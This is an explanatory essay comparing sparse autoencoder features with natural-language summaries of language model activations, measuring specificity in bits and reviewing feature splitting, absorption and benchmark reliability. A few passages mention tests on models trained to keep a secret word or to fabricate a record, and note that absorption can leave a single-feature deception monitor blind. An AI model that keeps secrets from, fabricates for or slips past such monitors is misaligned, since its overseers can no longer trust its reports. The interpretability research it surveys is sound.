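# How Fine-Grained Are Explanations of Model Activations? Sparse Feature Descriptions and Natural-Language Summaries Compared

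## Activations, and what makes one explanation of them finer than another

An explanation of an activation is text that describes, for a human reader, what a language model's internal numbers represent at one point in a document. Producing such explanations is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers produce them in two main ways. They can use a sparse autoencoder to split the numbers into a few hundred parts, each with a short label, or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which a second language model writes a few short paragraphs about the numbers as a whole. The activation oracle, which is related to the NLA, is a language model that takes an activation and a question about it and writes an answer.

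Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They say that the claims in NLA text are often more specific than the broad concepts that sparse autoencoders tend to capture. Whether this makes NLAs the finer tool depends on what "specific" means and which pieces of text one compares.

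### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare name may be several. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96), then turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

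The standard picture of what happens in between comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes its input from that vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step for token i at layer l as

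h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention part and f the output of its feed-forward part. So the vector after any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added since. The two parts do different jobs. The feed-forward part works on one position alone. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and this is why the vector over the last word of a page can hold something about the first line of it.

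An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A 1,000-token text in a 50-layer model gives 50,000 activations. Each contains from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual numbers in an activation vector have no meaning that one can rely on. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Any meaning would therefore be in directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below also contain about 100 times as many neurons (the elementary computing units) as the vector has numbers, and all of them have to communicate through it. The common guess, called the superposition hypothesis, is that the model fits in more meaningful directions than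 the vector has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly.

### Autoencoders and the fraction of variance explained

Both kinds of explanation use an autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) defines this for non-specialists as a network that learns to output its own input. An encoder turns the input into an internal code, and a decoder turns the code back into the input. With no limit on the code, the network could just copy the input. So the designers restrict the code, and the network has to find a description that is economical but still good enough to rebuild the input from.

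In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the code is a very long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, lay out the steps: the encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero, and the decoder then adds up the directions whose strengths remain. Written out, with the hat marking a reconstruction,

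ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, each f is its strength on this activation, and b is a fixed offset. A direction with its strength is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features on average were active at a given token.

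In an NLA, the code is English text. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a text of fewer than 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, must reproduce the activation from that text alone.

Both tools then get the same kind of grade, the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the true activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation over the whole test set; the double bars with the square mean "subtract number by number, square, and add up". The lower half of the fraction is the error of a lazy system that ignores its input and always answers with the average. Take a toy case with two activations, (4, 0) and (0, 4), whose average is (2, 2):

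- Always guessing (2, 2) gives a squared error of 8 on each.
- Rebuilding them as (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives a squared error of 2 on each, so FVE = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

An FVE of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the lazy system, and a bad enough reconstruction goes below 0.

Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 60% to 80% for NLAs on three later Claude models. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and layers differ, and the NLA team first scaled every activation to the same length, which changes the variance to be explained. Fraction of variance explained (FVE) also compares vectors with vectors, so it doesn't directly measure how much a person learns from reading the explanations.

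### One sentence, two explanations

A concrete case helps. In their appendix Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print a passage from their training data about a purge at the Korean court in 1519. It breaks off inside the name of the Joseon dynasty, just as the text is citing the royal annals. Here is an invented sentence in the same vein:

*What the ministers decided about Jo the next morning stands in the Annals of the Jos*

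The table shows a plausible list of active features and a plausible free-text summary for the activation at the last token, "Jos", at a middle layer. Both are invented for illustration, including the strengths.

| Aspect | Active features (strength, label) | Free-text summary |
|---|---|---|
| End of the text | 9.2 first piece of a name split over several tokens | "Jos" opens "Joseon"; the rest of the name must follow, then probably "Dynasty" |
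| Subject | 6.1 Korean history and culture; 3.8 kings and royal courts | The fate of a man named Jo at the Joseon court |
| Type of text | 4.4 titles of books and documents; 2.0 formal historical prose | An encyclopaedia-style article that cites the royal annals |
| Events | 2.7 meetings of officials; 1.9 criminal punishment | The ministers have met and sentenced Jo to exile |
| The rest | some 200 weaker features | (nothing) |

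Intuition won't settle which column is finer. Most people will say the right-hand one, because it mentions Jo, the dynasty, and the missing half of the word, but it also mentions an exile that the sentence doesn't support. The left-hand column has only broad labels, but it has a great many of them, with numbers attached.

### A definition, and a measure in bits

A state is compatible with an explanation if the explanation would be true of it. Explanation A is finer than explanation B if every state compatible with A is also compatible with B, and some states are compatible only with B. For example, "the text concerns the Joseon dynasty" is finer than "the text concerns East Asian history", because every text that fits the first also fits the second, while many texts about Chinese or Japanese history fit only the second.

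One explanation is finer than another if it rules out everything the other rules out, and more. This matches what people usually mean by detail, which is how much a claim rules out, or its specificity. But the definition leaves most pairs of explanations unranked. For example, some texts fit both "the text concerns Korean history" and "the text breaks off inside a word", but each description also fits texts that the other rules out, so neither is finer.

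Counting solves that. Imagine a corpus with 1,000,000 token positions and check at how many of them a claim is true. If it is true at n positions, its specificity in bits is

log₂(1,000,000 / n)

One bit means that the claim cuts the field in half, two bits that it cuts it to a quarter, and so on. With invented counts:

| Claim | True at | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The text concerns East Asian history | 20,000 positions | 5.6 |
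| The text concerns the Joseon dynasty | 400 positions | 11.3 |
| The text is in the middle of naming the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty | 20 positions | 15.6 |

The ceiling is 19.9 bits, for a claim that fits a single position.

Bits add up when claims are independent. Suppose "the text breaks off inside a word" is true at 50,000 positions, which gives it 4.3 bits. If that is independent of whether the text concerns East Asian history, both claims are true at 1,000 positions, and together they give 10 bits. Overlapping claims add less. A reader who already knows that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty learns nothing from being told that it concerns East Asian history.

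The measure has three weaknesses. First, it depends on the corpus. In a collection of Korean historical documents where 400,000 of the million positions concern the Joseon dynasty, the same claim carries only 1.3 bits. Second, someone has to judge at each position whether the claim is true. Third, a reader can do this for claims about the text, but the text gives them no way to check claims about the model's processing, such as "it has already settled on a rhyme", so they can't count the positions where those claims are true.

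The third weakness concerns explanations that contradict themselves. No state is compatible with such an explanation, so by the definition it is finer than any explanation that fits some state, and it has infinitely many bits. This matters in practice, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting NLA explanations for coherence, which included removing contradictory claims. The sensible unit to count is therefore a single claim, or a set of claims that could all be true together.

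### What specificity is not

"Granularity" is a loose term with at least two meanings. An explanation can be fine-grained because it distinguishes one state from similar states, which is specificity, or because it divides one state into many parts. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), on explanations of image classifiers, uses "semantic granularity" in the first sense, for the difference between what marks out a dog and what marks out a husky. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) varies granularity in the second sense by explaining a single neuron with different vocabularies, once with concepts for whole birds, such as species and colours, and once with concepts for parts of birds. "Wing" refers to a smaller piece of the bird than "sparrow" does, but it doesn't rule out more.

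An SAE represents an activation as a sum of parts along different directions, so a reader can see how much lies along each one. NLA text has no such breakdown, and its developers concede that there is no way to tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to a given sentence. But having many parts does not make any of them specific, and how finely an SAE divides an activation depends partly on the dictionary size chosen for training.

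Explanations also differ in their resolution across positions and layers, which is about where the tool reads activations rather than what it reports about them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use a baseline NLA that reads layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B at one token. They also built versions that receive 28 layers at once, a learned mixture of earlier positions, or the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. The best window size depended on the task. On models trained to keep a secret word, averaging over more positions steadily hurt recovery of the word, because the NLA's text contained it far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. When the model had fabricated a record, wider windows helped until they extended beyond the fabricated passage, because signs of the fabrication were spread evenly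 over it. For six of the secret words, the baseline NLA did better on an activation from an early layer than on one from layer 24, even though it was trained on layer 24. A poor explanation may therefore come from reading the wrong position or layer, even when the tool describes what it reads in enough detail.

Length is easy to mistake for detail. The NLA explanation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print for a couplet about a carrot runs to five paragraphs, most of which mention the rabbit, and each mention after the first adds few bits or none. But compressing NLA explanations to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, so the extra text did carry something the reconstructor could use. A longer text has room for more bits, but we have to count them to know whether it contains more.

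The last consideration is truth, because a claim can be extremely specific and still false. In the same study, the NLA said the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the royal annals. The text was about Korean historical records but did not contain that title. The claim therefore rules out nearly every state, including the one it was supposed to describe. The developers found that claims about themes held up more often than claims about details, as one would expect if a claim that excludes more has more ways to be wrong. Rewarding truth can also make explanations less specific. Bazzani and Mossing at first rewarded true claims and penalized false ones throughout training, but with extended training the explanations became vague and hedged, and vague explanations are seldom false.

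Precision and coverage are separate from specificity. Precision is the share of an explanation's claims that are true, and coverage is the share of what the activation encodes that the explanation mentions. Suppose an activation encodes ten things, and a summary makes eight claims, six of which are true and touch on five of the ten things. Precision is then 6/8, or 0.75, and coverage is 5/10, or 0.5, regardless of how many bits the claims carry. Coverage is much harder to measure because it requires knowing everything the activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that in general there is no ground truth for this, so they test in settings where they can anticipate some of what is encoded.

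Papers use "specific" and related terms inconsistently. Templeton and colleagues call a feature "specific" when the concept in its label is reliably present wherever the feature is active, so a very broad label can score very well. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports a "specificity" of at least 88%, meaning the share of non-matching examples that a judge correctly rejects given the label. Both measures check whether a label fits its feature, but neither counts how many states the label rules out. Some authors call that quantity "precision".

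### Three test cases

The distinctions are only worth having if they come apart in practice. Start with a long vague text about the annals sentence:

*The passage continues an established narrative in a measured tone. It concerns persons of some standing and the consequences of decisions. An expectation has built up which the following words will have to meet.*

Suppose the explanation continues in this manner for another hundred words and everything in it is true, so its precision is 1. If it fits 200,000 of the million positions, it carries 2.3 bits. A reader learns roughly that the text is formal prose about people.

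The label *"Jos" as the opening of "Joseon"* is short and exact, with six words and a single part. If it fits 20 positions, it carries 15.6 bits, nearly seven times as many as the long text. Its coverage is very poor, because it leaves out the ministers, Jo and everything else.

The interesting case is a list of broad labels. Take four, with invented counts:

- formal narrative prose, 100,000 positions, 3.3 bits
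- first piece of a split name, 50,000 positions, 4.3 bits
- East Asian history, 20,000 positions, 5.6 bits
- titles of books and documents, 10,000 positions, 6.6 bits

No label on the list reaches seven bits. If the four labels are independent, though, together they fit only 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 1 position. Four coarse labels therefore provide 19.9 bits, the maximum for this corpus. Real labels are not independent (book titles turn up more often in historical prose than in football reports), so it would take more of them to reach 19.9 bits, but a real list has hundreds.

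It follows that one cannot judge how finely a list of features describes a state by looking at the labels one at a time.

### A direction and a state

A feature label is a different sort of thing from a sentence in a summary, although the two seem alike and people therefore look at labels one at a time. To produce a label, a researcher collects texts on which one feature is strongly active and gives them to a language model. The labelling prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calls for one or two sentences on what the feature detects, focusing on the pattern common to all the examples. The label therefore describes a direction across all the texts in which that direction shows up. Nobody writes it with the annals sentence in view, and it may be months old by the time anyone runs that sentence through the model.

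A free-text summary describes a state: one activation, at one layer, over one token of one text. The verbalizer writes it afresh each time.

Labelling a feature and summarizing a state require nearly opposite choices about what to include. A good label leaves out whatever varies between the texts that activate the feature. If "Korean history and culture" is active on Jo's trial and also on an article about K-pop, the label should not mention Jo, but a good summary of the state during the trial text should. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a paper on generating feature labels, has a model screen the labels before use. The screening instructions require one unified property located close to the highlighted words and give no credit to a label that states only the topic of the whole sentence, although that topic is among the first things a reader would want from a summary of a state.

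A wrong label is wrong in the same way wherever its feature is active, so a user may notice the pattern and correct it once. An error in a summary is specific to that summary, because each activation gets a new text. Even the same activation gets a new text on a second run, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample the verbalizer's words at random from its probabilities. An SAE gives the same list for the same activation every time.

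The fair comparison is between a summary and the whole list of active features, with strengths, but the length of that list makes the comparison awkward. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that its SAEs have hundreds of features active out of dictionaries of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. At ten words a label, 250 active features make 2,500 words, several times the length of an NLA explanation. Keeping only the 20 strongest features makes the list readable but discards information, possibly the information that mattered. A language model could instead summarize the whole list, but the result would again be free text, and the model might add errors of its own. Any experiment that compares the tools has to choose how to present the features, and that choice can determine which tool performs better.

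The whole list also differs from any summary in that a feature missing from it has a strength of zero, which is a fact about the activation. When a summary doesn't mention deception, the verbalizer may have found nothing about it, or may have used its 500 tokens on other matters.

Activation oracles fit the same scheme, except that the person asking sets the level of detail. If 900,000 of the million positions are in English, then "yes" in reply to "Is this text in English?" carries 0.15 bits and "no" carries 3.3. Averaged over the corpus, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, however accurate the oracle is. The answer to an open question such as "What is this text about?" is not limited to one bit.

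The NLA's developers said that its claims are often more specific than the concepts SAE features capture. They were explaining why agreement between the two tools is hard to score, and had not measured specificity. They are very likely right when one claim is compared with one label, as the way labels are produced would suggest. But this doesn't establish whether five paragraphs about an activation rule out more states than 250 labels with their strengths.

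## How finely sparse autoencoders divide activations

The size of an SAE's dictionary and the number of features active on a single activation largely determine how broad its labels are and how many apply at once. Researchers set both before training, either directly or through a penalty. Neither comes from the language model under study, so a finer list of labels may reflect a bigger dictionary rather than anything about the model.

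### The equations and the two settings

An SAE works in two steps, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in the standard way. With h for the activation, as before:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

These are the encoder and decoder from the previous section in matrix form. The first line gives every feature a score, and σ sets the low scores to zero, which leaves f, the list of strengths. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets to make this quantity small:

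loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on lists that aren't sparse, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

The traditional sparsity penalty is the sum of the feature strengths. It drives most of them to zero, but because it increases with strength, it also makes the remaining features too weak. The penalty could also be reduced without increasing sparsity, by lengthening the feature directions and lowering the strengths in proportion, so designers fix the length of every direction at 1. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs apply this limit as an average over a batch, so some activations get more than k features and others fewer. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

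Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an open OpenAI model from 2019. The dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the number of active features hardly moved. Dividing one by the other shows how rarely the average feature is active, and the specificity measure in bits follows from that:

| Dictionary size | Active features | Average feature is active at | Bits | Squared error |
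|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 1 position in 22 | 4.4 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1 in 140 | 7.1 | 1.63 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1 in 2,239 | 11.1 | 1.14 |

So to learn that a feature of average frequency is active tells one far more in the largest SAE than in the smallest. In this plain sense, bigger dictionaries are finer. (Averages hide a lot here, since some features are active constantly and others almost never.)

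### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower features replace some of the original ones, an effect called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues recount an early example that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a format that writes computer files as long strings of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three features in its place, one active on the letters in such strings, another on the digits, and a third on stretches that encode ASCII, the standard code for plain text.

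The loss explains why this happens. With a single base64 feature, the SAE reconstructs every base64 activation from the same direction, varying only its strength. But the activation over a letter differs from the activation over a digit, so the SAE must either leave some error or activate another feature to correct it. A larger dictionary has room for a separate direction for each kind, combining what all base64 text shares with what is specific to the letters or the digits. One active feature is then enough, so the error falls without increasing the number of active features. The general base64 feature no longer helps reduce the loss, and its slot is used for another feature. Three directions still include what all base64 text shares, but no feature represents it alone.

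Features can split inside a single SAE too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used Google DeepMind's published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, to look for features that track the first letter of a word. One SAE had separate features for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". To detect such splits automatically, they trained a classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and counted a split if the second feature clearly improved the result. Splits were more frequent in sparser SAEs. They don't consider this much of a problem, since both features can still be found, and either the pair or a single "starts with L" feature may be preferable depending on the task.

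### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues examined a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 features, 59 of them active at a time. They found that feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with "s". It is active on most such words but not on "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. Feature 1085 responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

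The model still has the spelling information at that position, inside feature 1085, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations with known answers) can detect it. The direction of feature 1085 points only slightly towards the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does, but 1085 is about five times as strong on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. To check that this affects the model's output, the researchers set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the right letter dropped. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect vanished when they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before setting it to zero.

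Sparsity causes this too. "Short" always begins with "s", so a feature for the word can include the letter, which lets the SAE use one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the SAE reconstructed the data just as well, but its version of feature 0 did not activate whenever feature 1 was present, and its version of feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two.

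A feature's apparent scope is therefore unreliable. Someone who looks at the texts that activate feature 6510 most strongly will conclude that it means "starts with S", because the feature is off for the exceptions and they don't appear among those texts. Its real meaning is "starts with S, except for 'short' and any other words that have absorbed the letter". Measured in bits, this is slightly more specific than "starts with S" because it is true at fewer positions, but the added specificity isn't useful.

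Absorption also weakens an advantage of feature lists over summaries. A strength of zero means only that this SAE did not use this feature here, and another feature may still represent the property. A reader of the whole list can sometimes infer the property (anyone who sees the label "short" knows the first letter), but a monitor that tracks only one feature, such as one for deception, can't. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider or sparser SAEs, which are the ones people would choose to get narrower features.

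### The hope for a smallest unit

Splitting would not be a serious problem if it eventually stopped. Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would converge on the model's own units. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical if they are unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They ran one experiment on completeness and one on atomicity.

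To test completeness, the researchers added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If an added feature lowers the smaller SAE's error, it adds information the smaller one lacked. If it raises the error, the feature is a new version of something the smaller SAE already had, which is now represented twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the GPT-2 SAEs, features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE did noticeably worse than usual on texts containing that phrase.

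A bigger dictionary both adds subjects that the smaller one missed and splits subjects that the smaller one already had.

The other experiment tested whether the features of a large SAE are themselves sums of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions of one SAE and trained a second SAE on them, as though they were activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and represented each feature with about four of them. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) then read descriptions of a feature's parts and tried to pick that feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE, which suggests that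 many features of large SAEs are combinations of features from small ones.

Their example uses three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square needs two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. Sparsity favours the larger dictionary because fewer features are active. Its features are also more specific, since "blue square" rules out more than "blue". Enlarging a dictionary can therefore help an SAE distinguish states more finely while dividing each state into fewer parts.

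Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and that users should try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. Their evidence against completeness is solid for the SAEs they compared, although it can't rule out a complete dictionary. Their evidence that the features aren't atomic is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the missing 45% might include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE is also an SAE with a chosen size and sparsity, so there is no more reason to think its parts are the smallest units than to think the original features are. The study covered two language models and no very large SAEs. Still, anyone who says that an SAE's features are the model's natural units now has to explain why one size should be the right one.

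### Several grains at once, or one chosen by length

One reply is to stop choosing. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested dictionaries, named after the Russian dolls. The features have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each of which uses only the features up to a certain point:

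loss = ‖h − ĥ(first m₁ features)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(first m₂ features)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(all features)‖²

There is also a small extra term, as in standard SAEs. The first group must rebuild the activation as well as it can on its own, so its features have to be general, while later groups can specialize.

The design targets absorption. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature skipped "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary discourages this because the early group of features must also reconstruct activations alone, and it would then do badly on "Lily". On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the nested SAE's general features stayed active whichever special case was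 present. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active, absorption was much lower than in standard SAEs, but reconstruction was slightly worse.

This helps anyone who reads the labels, because the list can contain both "female name" and "Lily". But it doesn't discover natural levels, because the designers choose where each group ends or draw the cut-off points at random. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that features aren't guaranteed to be the same across training runs or sparsity levels.

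Another reply is to choose the size by a rule. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to a friend, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. For each active feature one has to send its strength, at B bits, and its place in a dictionary of D entries, at log₂ D bits. With L₀ features active, that makes at most about

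L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, the description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same 7 bits takes 5,376 bits, although that version has no error and the SAE's explains only 93% of the variance. A dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text would be better than the SAE by sparsity alone, since only one feature is ever active, but naming that feature takes about 2,000 bits by the same formula. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, apparently because the two terms were multiplied instead of added, but the SAE's description is shorter either way.

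The rule also says when a split is worth it. Take two properties, A and B, each present at 10% of positions. The SAE can have a feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The split version always has fewer active features on average. To compare lengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the average number of bits needed to say whether a feature is on:

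- Without the split the cost is H(0.1) + H(0.1) = 0.938 bits.
- If A and B are independent, both are present at 1% of positions, and the split version costs H(0.09) + H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. Splitting is a waste.
- If they nearly always come together, say at 8% of positions, it costs H(0.02) + H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits. Splitting pays.

That is a sensible criterion, and it would keep "blue" and "square" separate unless most blue things were square. But the user still has to choose how much error to tolerate, and a stricter tolerance can favour a different dictionary, so the choice of dictionary is still partly arbitrary. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full selection procedure on images of handwritten digits, where it selected features that look like pen strokes rather than specks or whole digits. They did not try it on a language model.

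### Random baselines

All of this assumes that the features come from the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption in two ways.

In their first test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 present at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. The most common features appeared at about 1 position in 16, and the rarest at about 1 in 300,000. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three, including Matryoshka SAEs, recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Measured in bits by their rarity, the true features ranged from 4 to 18, and the SAEs found those at the low end of that range. This is a direct problem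 for the claim that SAEs are fine-grained, because highly specific features are rare by definition. The data were simpler than real activations, with no correlations between features, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realism would only make the task harder.

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, they compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. In one variant they froze the decoder, so all feature directions stayed random. In another they froze the encoder, so what each feature responds to was fixed at random, apart from its threshold. In the "soft-frozen" variant, feature directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 features active. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies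 a concept such as a language or a profession. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels written for the soft-frozen features scored almost as well as labels for trained ones, at 0.88 against 0.90.

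Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In their own tests across models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The soft-frozen variant is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a free component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any direction that training favours. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each feature is active, which is all that a label describes. Freezing the encoder is a better test of labels, and in that variant only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

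A dictionary with a large random part can still produce narrow, sensible-looking features and respectable scores. With tens of thousands of features, some will align with any given concept by chance, so a list of specific labels is poor evidence that the model itself makes those distinctions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method.

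### Benchmarks and seeds

If there is no natural size, researchers would want to choose an SAE's size and design by test results, and SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for this. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited it. Two of its tests measure whether deleting certain features removes one concept without harming others. Their scores can fall during training, so that an untrained SAE looks better than a trained one, and Chanin advises against using them at all.

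The other tests do better but are noisy. Chanin scored one SAE five times, varying the random choices in the test, and concluded that two single runs of the one-feature probing test must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above differ by 0.03, so a single run of that test on each would hardly be enough to tell them apart.

He also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of nested levels, each three times with different random seeds, which set the starting values. Only seven of the 34 measures showed differences between the four designs beyond chance variation, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the others, including one-feature probing, a different design scored best with each seed. If someone chooses how many levels of detail an SAE should have from a single benchmark run,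 the choice will mostly depend on the seed.

Seeds affect the features as well as the scores. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the starting values among the known weaknesses of SAEs, and cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states its finding, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. This bears on uniqueness, the canonical property that Leask and colleagues did not test in either experiment. If a narrow feature appears in one training run but not in the next, the fineness of the list depends partly on chance.

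### Rare features under paraphrase

Fine features can also disappear when only the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 in all combinations of three dictionary sizes and three values of k, with three seeds each, and measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. For features active at 0.5% to 5% of positions, the result depended on k and hardly at all on dictionary size:

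| Setting | Rare features that survive a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 65%, 59%, 50% |
| Dictionary of 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 58%, 59%, 57% |

At k = 128, many features score just above the cut-off for being kept, so a small shift in the activation can push one out. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a longer list describes the activation more accurately, but its narrower entries are less dependable. Some of these features may represent the wording itself, in which case they should change with it. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) found across 27 SAEs that putting the same request in a different format or adding irrelevant context changed the active features more than small edits to its words did.

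The "rare" features in Huang and colleagues' test carry only about 4 to 8 bits each. The researchers left rarer features out of the averages because there were too few examples to measure, so the most specific features in these dictionaries have no stability figure.

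## How specific the labels on sparse features are

A feature's label can be much more general or much more specific than the feature itself. Even if a feature is active at only one position in ten thousand, a reader learns from it only what the label conveys.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 hand-labelled features from two small models. The researchers who labelled them used only 235 different labels, and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". They recorded in their notes that one of these 101 features was active in algebra, another in scientific texts, and another in several languages, but they left these details out of the labels, which averaged three words. Telling 722 features apart takes 9.5 bits of information and the labels provide 6.65, so someone who knows only the label is still choosing among about seven features.

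These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels concern singular and plural forms, so the collection is skewed toward them. The 101 features also come from 18 different layers, and a user would normally know which layer a feature comes from. But a reader would not guess from the label "plural nouns" that the feature has anything to do with algebra.

### How a language model labels a feature

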